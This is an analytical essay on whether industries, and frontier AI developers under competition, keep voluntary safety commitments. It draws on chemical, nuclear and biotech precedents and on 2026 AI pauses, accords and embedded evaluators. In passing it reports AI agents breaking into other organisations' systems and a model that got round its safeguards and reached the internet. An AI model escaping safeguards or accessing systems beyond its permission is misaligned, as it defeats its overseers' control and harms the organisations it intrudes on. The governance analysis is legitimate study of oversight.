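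Many economists expect a code like this to fail in two ways. The worst performers may join to hide among better ones, which economists call adverse selection. (Here "selection" means which firms choose to join, not which firms grow.) Members may also make less effort once the code protects their reputation, a form of moral hazard. Some sociologists are more hopeful. They argue that managers dislike being embarrassed in front of their peers, that a code can change what managers value, and that regular meetings help companies learn cheaper ways to reduce pollution.

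### Whether members polluted less

King and Lenox tested these predictions with data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms. US plants above a certain size must report their releases of toxic chemicals. King and Lenox weighted 246 of these chemicals by the size of spill that triggers an emergency response. The threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much. They predicted each plant's emissions from its size and branch of the industry, and scored it by how far its actual emissions were above or below that figure.

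The firms that joined Responsible Care were larger, better known and more focused on chemicals than those that did not, so they had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. But members also polluted more than similar firms in the same branch of the industry, and they tended to work in more polluting branches. Adverse selection would produce this pattern, although King and Lenox acknowledge that members may simply have reported their emissions more carefully.

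Michael Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared the self-regulation programmes of four trade associations in *Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection* (2003). They concluded that programmes without explicit sanctions attract the worse-performing firms.

After joining, members improved more slowly than non-members. The gap was small, about a ninth of the standard deviation of firms' yearly changes, but statistically significant. It was no longer significant when King and Lenox used a fixed-effects model, which removes lasting differences between firms. That model estimates the effect of membership only from firms that joined or left during the period, and few did, since membership in the sample grew only from 130 firms to 160. The study is therefore better evidence that Responsible Care did not speed up improvement than that it slowed it down.

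The industry as a whole still cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, which Lenox attributed mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). After 1990, non-members' yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by only about 2. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped most by drawing critics' attention to the firms outside it. If so, a voluntary code can put pressure on firms that never signed it while shielding its members from criticism.

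An early draft by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, criticised these results because King and Lenox had not fully accounted for firms' reasons for joining, which could bias the comparison in either direction. It also objected that they had estimated changes in plant size partly from production figures that companies reported inconsistently. For example, a plant whose output fell by a fifth might enter 0.8, 8 or 80 on the same form.

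Gamper-Rabindran and Finger addressed the first problem by looking for reasons to join that had nothing to do with the plant they were studying. If local regulators force Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, for example, meeting the code then costs Dow less. Dow is therefore more likely to join, which would make its Louisiana plant a member too. Since New Jersey's rules do not directly affect Louisiana's emissions, any later change in Louisiana is more plausibly due to membership. The method fails if lessons from one plant make it cheaper to clean up another.

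The published version, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), applied this approach to 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent relative to comparable plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so membership offset roughly four years of that decline.

### Fewer accidents

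The same two economists found a much more favourable result for accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69.3 per cent. When they matched members with similar non-members, the estimate fell to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. The lower estimate still implied savings of $180 million a year, but the gap between the two estimates makes the size of the benefit very uncertain.

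A likely explanation for the contrast with pollution is that accidents hurt the company that has them. An explosion destroys equipment, injures staff and makes the news, whereas routine emissions mostly harm people outside the plant and attract less notice. King and Lenox similarly contrast overfishing, which hurts the fishermen themselves, with pollution, which hurt chemical companies mainly through their reputation. They note that a trade association can defend a reputation by changing perceptions instead of conduct.

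AI developers face both kinds of risk. A failure that embarrasses a developer or drives away its customers resembles a chemical accident, and self-regulation may make such failures less common. Harm that is spread thinly across outsiders, or that nobody can trace to one company, is more like routine emissions.

### Outside certification

The association gradually tightened Responsible Care. As Nash explains in *Industry Codes of Practice* (2002), it began offering optional verification in 1994, and in 1996 it began giving a board committee the names of members that were lagging behind. In 2000 it decided to rank members on parts of the code and circulate the ranking among them. Some companies reportedly resigned under this pressure. The Duke Chronicle reported that a spokesman, replying to King and Lenox's findings in 2002, said a modernised management system had replaced the old codes.

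From 2005 the association made every member obtain certification from an outside body, so researchers could compare members' plants before and after the change with plants outside the programme. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, studied 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 plants over the same period and found no significant effect on the frequency or severity of accidents.

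These results do not rule out a small benefit, but they count against the idea that an outside certificate was the main thing missing. What the certifier examines probably matters. According to Nash, the earlier, optional verification checked that a company had a written plan for a chemical spill in transit, but not whether the plan worked. An AI developer could pass a similar audit by producing a risk policy and naming the staff responsible for it, even if those staff had no power to delay a release.

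In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, an essay for the Tuck School of Business, King cites a government report that says his research with Lenox helped Responsible Care achieve its promise. The certification studies give little support to that view. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) states that nearly 1,200 member facilities undergo third-party audits and that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6 per cent since 2017. Without a comparison with non-members, it is unclear how much of the reduction is due to the programme.

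### Distributors that expelled their members

Chemical distributors adopted a stricter code, the Responsible Distribution Process, in 1991. Their association suspended several members for missing the first self-assessment deadline. In 1995 it expelled three others for refusing to send their policies to an outside verifier, and it later expelled another nine for refusing site inspections. By April 2000 inspectors had completed more than 120 visits, and only three companies had done badly enough to need another.

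Nash traces this severity to the distributors' business partners. Responsible Care obliged chemical manufacturers to check how distributors handled their products, and a manufacturer could refuse to deal with a distributor that failed. Distributors already faced a different audit from each supplier, so a common inspection saved them trouble. Some manufacturers wanted more than paperwork, and 18 of them paid for a further inspection of distributors' practices, such as how they unloaded hazardous chemicals from trucks.

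The manufacturers were not competing with the distributors for the same customers, so they lost little by being strict. Expulsion could also do a distributor some harm, because membership helped it win business, although the association kept the names of expelled companies secret. The case is good evidence that a trade body can enforce its rules, but it doesn't show that enforcement improved safety, because Nash had no data on whether the distributors became safer.

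Large customers, insurers and suppliers of computing power could similarly require an inspection of an AI developer's safety practices before doing business with it. This would work less well where the supplier also builds AI models, because it would be judging a rival.

### Nuclear operators as hostages of each other

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. US electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) the same year. Joseph Rees called his 1994 history of it *Hostages of Each Other*, because a serious accident at any reactor could turn the public and the government against all of them.

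INPO sends teams to inspect each plant about every two years. The teams include experienced staff from other electricity companies, who know what a well-run control room looks like. INPO grades each plant, and the companies' chief executives learn one another's grades at a private meeting. An executive whose plant does badly must therefore face the people whose businesses it has put at risk.

The grades also have financial consequences. The operators jointly own an insurer that covers damage to their plants, and it takes INPO's assessments into account when setting premiums. Federal law also requires all operators to contribute if an accident at one plant causes more damage than that plant's liability insurance covers. Each company therefore has a financial as well as a reputational stake in how the others run their plants.

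INPO can turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can close a plant. According to King and Lenox, INPO had twice shown the commission its assessment of a plant, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. Rees called the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO could usually keep its findings confidential, which encouraged operators to be frank with inspectors, but everyone knew that it could report a company that ignored them to the commission.

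Rees judged INPO highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. His evidence is a detailed history with no comparison group, unlike the Responsible Care studies. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that in concentrated industries nearly all firms tend to join such programmes at once, which leaves almost no non-members to compare them with. The commission also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, so some of the improvement may be due to those rules.

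The operators also faced much less competition. King and Lenox note that government regulation reduced economic rivalry among them. Most had a local monopoly, and state authorities let them recover approved costs from customers. If one company spent an extra month on repairs, its customers could not switch to a neighbour that had skipped them. In the race models of Han and colleagues, by contrast, a careful developer can lose the entire prize to a faster rival. INPO shows that a company's peers can inspect it well, but it is weak evidence on whether inspection can remain effective when companies are racing each other.

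### The pause on recombinant DNA

Molecular biologists raced one another, though mostly for scientific credit. In the early 1970s they learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make new toxins. The other would insert DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer.

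Researchers appear to have respected the pause, which lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to resume most of the work under safeguards. Riskier experiments required more secure laboratories, and some required bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The conference advised against the most dangerous experiments.

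The scientists' agreement had no legal force, but in June 1976 their main US funder, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), issued guidelines based on the Asilomar recommendations and made compliance a condition of its grants. Universities set up committees to oversee the work because they could lose funding over a violation. A laboratory that depended on public money had little to gain by breaking the rules, especially as it would have to publish its methods to get credit for a discovery.

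Even so, in early 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, who were racing other groups to clone the insulin gene, used a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the clones and repeated the work with an approved carrier. The guidelines did not bind private companies that took no NIH money, although many said they would follow them.

Commercial stakes were still small when the pause began. Genentech, one of the first companies to build a business on the technique, was founded in 1976, and the first drug made with it, human insulin, reached the market in 1982. The NIH began to relax its guidelines in the late 1970s, as experience suggested that the risks were lower than many had feared. Asilomar is therefore a precedent for a short, clearly defined pause among researchers who share a funder. A frontier AI developer that stopped work for seven months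 would give up revenue and investment, and no single funder could make its rivals stop too.

### The law in the background

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied when companies keep their promises to police themselves, using data on US industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of punishment. Facilities with a poor record of obeying the law, which most needed to change, were less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation cannot replace enforcement backed by penalties.

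The finding about explicit threats complicates the usual advice to regulate by threatening heavy penalties. A company that promises reform only to escape a particular penalty may lose interest once the threat has passed. Regular inspection of the whole industry works differently because it also assures a company willing to reform that inspectors are checking its competitors.

Coglianese and Nash (2016), in *Motivating Without Mandates*, reviewed research on voluntary environmental programmes, mostly ones run by governments. Any effects researchers detected were generally small. The programmes worked best when officials had the resources to verify companies' claims and mandatory rules were a real prospect. Yet avoiding such rules is one of the main reasons companies join. If legislators take a voluntary programme as a reason not to act, it can therefore weaken the threat of regulation it depends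 on.

### Conditions for restraint among competitors

| Case | Who checks conduct | What a violator can lose | Strength of commercial rivalry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care before certification | The company itself | Standing among other members | Strong |
| Chemical distributors | Outside inspectors | Membership and business with manufacturers | Strong |
| Nuclear operators | INPO and staff from other operators | Standing, cheaper insurance and, through the regulator, permission to operate | Weak |
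| Recombinant DNA researchers | University committees and the NIH | Research grants | Weak at first |

Concern for a shared reputation led chemical companies and nuclear operators to agree to self-regulation, but it did not make the chemical companies keep their commitments on pollution. Self-regulation is easier in an industry with few firms because a large firm bears more of the damage from the industry's bad reputation, and because the firms can monitor one another more easily. However, each firm's defection also does more harm to the others. The threat of expulsion is effective only if outsiders treat members better than non-members, as the manufacturers did with distributors.

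King and Lenox proposed that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", who can see what a firm does and gain nothing by favouring or harming it. The nuclear case and the NIH guidelines support this. With so few cases and so many differences between them, nobody can tell how much each condition contributes. It is also unclear whether informed outsiders would be enough in an industry where the winner expects to take most of the market, because the two clearest successes involved little commercial rivalry.

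There are few AI developers, and an AI disaster would probably damage all their reputations, but unlike nuclear operators, they compete directly with one another. Their conduct is also harder to observe than a chemical plant's. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because US law had required plants to report their emissions since before the programme began, and they warned that in many industries such a study would be almost impossible. AI companies have mostly written their own safety commitments and chosen what to disclose about keeping them, so outsiders have much less evidence for judging their conduct.

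## Have AI companies kept their own safety commitments under competition?

AI developers have little time to wait for one another. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in November 2026 that only a few months usually separate the US companies, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Other figures suggest even smaller gaps. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, a record score of 174 on the research group Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many tests. The previous record was 169, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The record had been rising by about 14 points a year, so a 5-point lead equalled about four months of progress. By 17 November, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly matched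 Claude Fable 5.2. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put the best downloadable Chinese model about three months behind the best closed models.

At 14 points a year, a six-week delay sets a developer back about 1.6 points, or a third of Anthropic's November lead. The loss could be larger or smaller, because progress has been speeding up and a company can sometimes make up lost time later. But a promise to hold back a dangerous model applies when a company has a strong new model and its rivals are about to release theirs, which is when a delay loses the most ground.

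In February 2025, Anthropic's safety staff warned that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was nearly ready for release, might help people make biological weapons. Rivals were hurrying out their own models, and Anthropic was closing an investment round that valued it at more than $61 billion. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, ordered further tests, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. He called the decision "painful". After almost a week, the team concluded that the model was less capable than it had feared, and Anthropic released it. Anthropic followed its own policy, but this delayed the release by only a few days because the tests eased the team's concerns.

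### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven US companies promised the White House that they would test their models before release, protect the models' parameters from theft and report publicly on their capabilities. More companies joined later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 of the companies on what they had disclosed. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, but the average was a little over half. On protecting parameters from theft, the average was 17 per cent and 11 companies scored zero. A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its promise, since it may have good security that it doesn't describe, but it does mean that outsiders could not tell whether the promise had been kept.

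At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies each agreed to publish a safety framework, a document that sets out which risks would be intolerable and how the company would respond to them. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds in their frameworks. As written, this promise required a company to stop even if its rivals continued, but each company chose its own thresholds.

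*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of the resulting frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that adopted every good practice already in its rivals' frameworks would have scored 52 per cent. Few companies had specified the capabilities at which they would pause development.

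Haste also affected what safety information companies published, and when. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its safety information some weeks later. That August, 60 British lawmakers accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honouring them. It had labelled the first version experimental. If a company can call a widely available model experimental, it can decide for itself when its promises begin to apply.

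### How competition entered the frameworks

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which governs its testing for severe risks, to let it adjust its safeguards if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also said it would keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

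The reasoning behind such a clause is that withholding a capability protects few people if they can already get it elsewhere. Critics saw the start of a race to the bottom, in which the least careful developer sets the standard for everyone. The clause resembles the conditional strategy in the models of Han and colleagues, where a developer starts out careful and then copies its rival's last move. OpenAI's conditions make its version milder, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them.

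Anthropic's October 2024 policy already had a similar provision in a footnote, and Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 framework that one company's precautions are worth much less if others do not adopt them.

DeepSeek, a Chinese rival, soon did the kind of thing these provisions anticipate. In December 2025 it released v3.2, a downloadable model nearly as capable as the best US models, with documentation that mentioned no safety testing before release. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* argued that this would strengthen the case for US companies to cut corners on safety too. The model was probably not capable enough to be dangerous, so it would not have met OpenAI's condition, though a more capable successor might.

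In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. The commitment had been part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. The new version instead promised regular public reports on risk and published safety goals, and it separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead".

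Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, welcomed the reports but worried that without a fixed threshold, the danger could rise gradually with no single moment that sets off an alarm. Game theory partly supports both sides. If developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, one that stops alone loses ground and may not make anyone safer, but if they are in a stag hunt, one that withdraws a public promise to stop gives its rivals less reason to be careful.

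### A request for brakes, and a pause

In the summer of 2026 several developers disclosed that AI agents they were testing had broken into other organisations' computer systems. On 28 July employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement with 1,171 signatures. "Pacing" means limiting how fast AI capabilities advance, without stopping development, so that safety work can keep up. The signatories said that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing.

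The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, but they did not ask any company to slow down. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, said they wanted the option to slow down, not a pause. The signatories also disagreed about the merits of pacing. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes one Google employee who thought that deliberate pacing might do more harm than good but preferred a plan to a panic. OpenAI replied that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future", according to CNA's *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*.

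Three weeks later OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it meant to release next. In this stage of training, a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold while it carried out smaller tests. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that these steps took substantial engineering work, delayed research, and required monitoring that added an estimated 20 per cent to the computing power needed for the activity it covered.

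OpenAI slowed AI training partly because its Astra model showed signs of reaching the "critical" level of hacking ability, at which its framework called for a halt until it had better controls. This is among the best evidence that a framework can change what a company does. The evidence is limited, because a serious incident had already embarrassed OpenAI and some Astra training continued in more secure conditions. The Financial Times had reported that OpenAI had dissolved the team responsible for assessing severe risks. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026), OpenAI denied this and said that specialists in each risk now reported to its head of safety.

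### The September essay

Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned in early September and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) describes the responses his posts drew from other researchers and from legislators of both parties. On 12 September, four days after the posts, Amodei called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly.

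Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing AI development. AI was greatly speeding up progress by increasingly helping to build its own successors, and the summer's incidents showed what a more capable group of misbehaving agents could do. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with other governments. He said Anthropic would take the first step alone. He thought a slowdown had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from studying them. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by contrast, suggested that leading developers might agree to limit the growth of AI capability to a certain rate per year.

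Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the heads of three rival developers endorsed Amodei's essay within nine hours. Elon Musk, whose SpaceXAI makes the Grok models, wrote that "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to admit evaluators too. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work.

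Each endorsement required little of the person giving it, and the endorsers had other interests. *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* (IBTimes Australia) notes that Anthropic was a major customer of Musk's data centres. Musk and Hassabis also had their own proposals. According to *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026), Musk wanted competitors to examine one another's models before release, and Hassabis wanted an industry-wide standards body to test them. Altman made a more tangible concession when he said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do.

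David Sacks, a technology investor who advises President Trump, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they did not, their appeal for regulation was a bid for rules that would favour them. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* similarly complained that none of the companies had named a forthcoming model that it would delay.

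OpenAI did pause training and evaluation of its most capable models that month, after one of them got round its safeguards and reached the internet, and on 28 September it halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Like the August pause, these steps followed trouble with particular models. They show that OpenAI would accept a delay once it knew of a problem, which is a narrower commitment than slowing down in advance.

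### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The heads of Microsoft and the chip maker AMD attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

The signatories agreed that each company should have four layers of control, which The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes:

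1. Internal controls to monitor what models can do, and to stop them from breaking into computer systems.
2. An internal team to check that those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess them as well.
4. An independent committee of the company's board to receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

They also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards, and accepted that it might make sense to turn the measures into law later. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Infosecurity Magazine noted that the accord created no new legal requirements.

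Commentators disagreed about the accord. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the free-market Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed it as a route to self-regulation but noted that questions remained. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* argued that nobody would slow down until the consequences of safety failures outweighed the gains from racing ahead.

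The accord includes an outside check from the start. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme added one only later, and it made no discernible difference to the programme's results. The accord also sends the auditors' findings to the company's own board. A company that ignores them risks embarrassment if someone tells the public, but the accord itself imposes no fine or loss of business. The four layers also don't limit how fast a company may advance, so a developer could satisfy all of them while releasing models at twice its previous rate.

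### Anthropic's November delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model. The start moved from November to January at the earliest, a delay of at least six weeks. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* reports that Anthropic used the time to move staff to security work, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

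Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make future models more capable, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. The delay is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more capable successors.

In the same essay, Amodei recommended a law setting this wait at 60 to 90 days for every frontier developer, which is four to six times as long as the wait Anthropic accepts on its own. The difference gives a rough idea of how much competition weakens a voluntary promise. Part of it may instead reflect caution about an untried measure, since Anthropic calls the period experimental and may lengthen it.

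Investors did not visibly punish the delay. Anthropic's share price rose by 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, less than two weeks after the company had sold shares to the public. One day's trading in a new and volatile stock proves little, but it is a reason to doubt that shareholders will always punish a company for being cautious.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published an essay a few hours after Amodei's. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that they said the September pause had come at a "real competitive cost" and that OpenAI was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards. They proposed that developers agree on capability thresholds and show that they have adequate safeguards before crossing each one. They suggested measuring capability by perplexity, a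 statistic for how well a model predicts text, though OpenAI's chief scientist had already conceded that it is hard to compare between companies. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that Altman and Brockman did not specify who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement.

### What the companies released meanwhile

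| Company and date | What it held back | What it released around the same time |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Two weeks of reinforcement learning, and its largest planned run until further tests | GPT-6 Astra, before 12 September, to a limited set of users |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Training and evaluation of its most capable models, and the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra, by 17 November |
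| Anthropic, November 2026 | Pretraining of its next model, for at least six weeks | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, three weeks before it announced the delay |

Anthropic also released Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September, shortly before Amodei's first essay. Google published an account of the safety work on its Gemini 4 Argon model in October. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* cites The Washington Post's observation that leading companies kept releasing advanced models after calling for a slowdown.

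The measurements show no slowdown either. Claude Fable 5.2's score was above the earlier trend, and METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. Progress might have been faster without the delays, and postponing a training run affects the following year's models more than finished ones. By late November Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models and postponed the full internal use of one. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reports that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI thought their companies' strongest unreleased models could no longer be released safely. If so, the gap between the companies' internal models and the ones they sell may be growing, and public releases will become a poorer guide to whether anyone is slowing down.

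### Evaluators inside the companies

OpenAI complained that it could not see its rivals' standards, a problem that embedded evaluators are supposed to solve. These are outside assessors who have continuing access to a company, much as an employee does. Amodei compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic promised them desks, badges, company laptops and permissions "mostly comparable" to those of its internal risk assessment teams. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trained its models as well as the finished products.

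METR began this work at Anthropic in October, reviewing internal data and interviewing staff. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimates that progress had doubled in speed. METR also concluded that Anthropic had understated the acceleration in its August risk report. That METR publicly corrected Anthropic within weeks shows that the review was more than a formality. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

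The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in his newsletter, thezvi, that the promise had "not entirely survived contact with reality". He credited companies with letting evaluators in, but said they had stopped short of full access because it was expensive and exposed trade secrets. Competition therefore limits evaluators' access, which is meant to make restraint possible among competing companies.

Some of this secrecy may be useful, since in the race models, revealing a developer's capability can make its rivals less careful. The ideal evaluator would confirm that a company is keeping to a limit without revealing how far ahead it is. METR did nearly the reverse when it published its estimate, which let rivals know that Anthropic was speeding up.

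OpenAI had promised evaluators the same kind of access, and a dispute soon arose over how its staff could talk to them. On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information. The researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety (Associated Press, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

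The public record does not show what the three disclosed, so it is not possible to tell from it who is right. The dismissals may have the same effect on other employees either way. Evaluators rely on staff to tell them where to look, and the researchers wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement. The nuclear operators' institute had the support of a regulator that could close a plant, but evaluators have no such support. They work at the company's invitation, and if it narrows their access, their main recourse is to complain in public.

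### Can rivals legally agree to slow down?

US antitrust law makes it illegal for competitors to agree to restrain trade, and courts are especially hostile to agreements that limit output. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to release no new models for six months, they would be limiting the supply of their main product. Good motives might not make the agreement legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding among its members because, the society argued, it would lead to unsafe buildings. The court held that competitors cannot justify such an agreement by arguing that competition itself is dangerous.

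Antitrust regulators have reason to be suspicious of agreements between competitors to slow development. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the main car makers of agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and they settled the case. Such an agreement can protect or cheat the public, and outsiders may not be able to tell which.

Under antitrust law, a company may still slow down on its own, even if it hopes that others will follow. The difficult cases fall between independent action and an agreement. Lawfare cites a market-leading developer that said it would expect to slow or pause if others at the frontier verifiably did the same. Such an assurance could resolve a stag hunt, in which each company is willing to cooperate only if it expects the others to, but an opposing lawyer could describe it as an offer to restrict output. The Lawfare article argues that real and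 perceived legal uncertainty discourages companies from working together on safety, and that this problem is most severe for a coordinated pause.

Chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September, within a week of Amodei's first essay. They alleged that the companies' leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press. Similar behaviour does not by itself prove an agreement, and the releases that followed make it harder to argue that the companies had carried one out. Even a weak case can make company lawyers wary of future joint statements.

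Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver from antitrust law. Altman replied that the companies could begin without a waiver or legislation, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* They were partly talking about different measures. A company can admit evaluators, publish its safety tests or postpone its own training run without anyone's permission. But companies may need permission to agree on a shared timetable, which would keep a careful company from falling behind. Leading companies could also use a waiver to protect their position against newcomers. When the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about an exemption in November, most opposed a formal one but welcomed guidance from regulators on what the law already permits.

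### The race to the top

Amodei argues that competition, as well as agreements, can push companies to raise their standards, which he calls a race to the top. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes an example from hiring. Many candidates choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and Amodei asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He reports a similar effect, at times, among customers and in the media.

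This claim about selection pressure is plausible because a small number of researchers are very valuable to these companies. Coxon's resignation suggests that staff have influence, although the essay's appearance four days later does not prove that he caused it. Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but warns that candidates who want to seem a good fit for Anthropic may exaggerate how much they care about the practice, which would give the other companies a false impression.

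Amodei's testimony about his own company is weak evidence. Better evidence would be a practice that rivals adopted after Anthropic did, without a law or scandal to push them, and kept when it became burdensome. Safety frameworks meet the first condition. Anthropic published one in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024, just before the Seoul summit. The frameworks meet the second condition less well. A provision for lowering safeguards when a rival does appeared first in Anthropic's policy, and similar language later appeared in Google DeepMind's and OpenAI's. Anthropic has since withdrawn its promise to pause. Companies can evidently adopt one another's exceptions as readily as their precautions, though each may have reached this exception independently.

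Embedded evaluators spread even faster, at least as a promise. Altman accepted the idea two and a half hours after Amodei published it. Costly delays fit the theory less well, because OpenAI paused training in August after an incident, three months before Anthropic announced its own delay.

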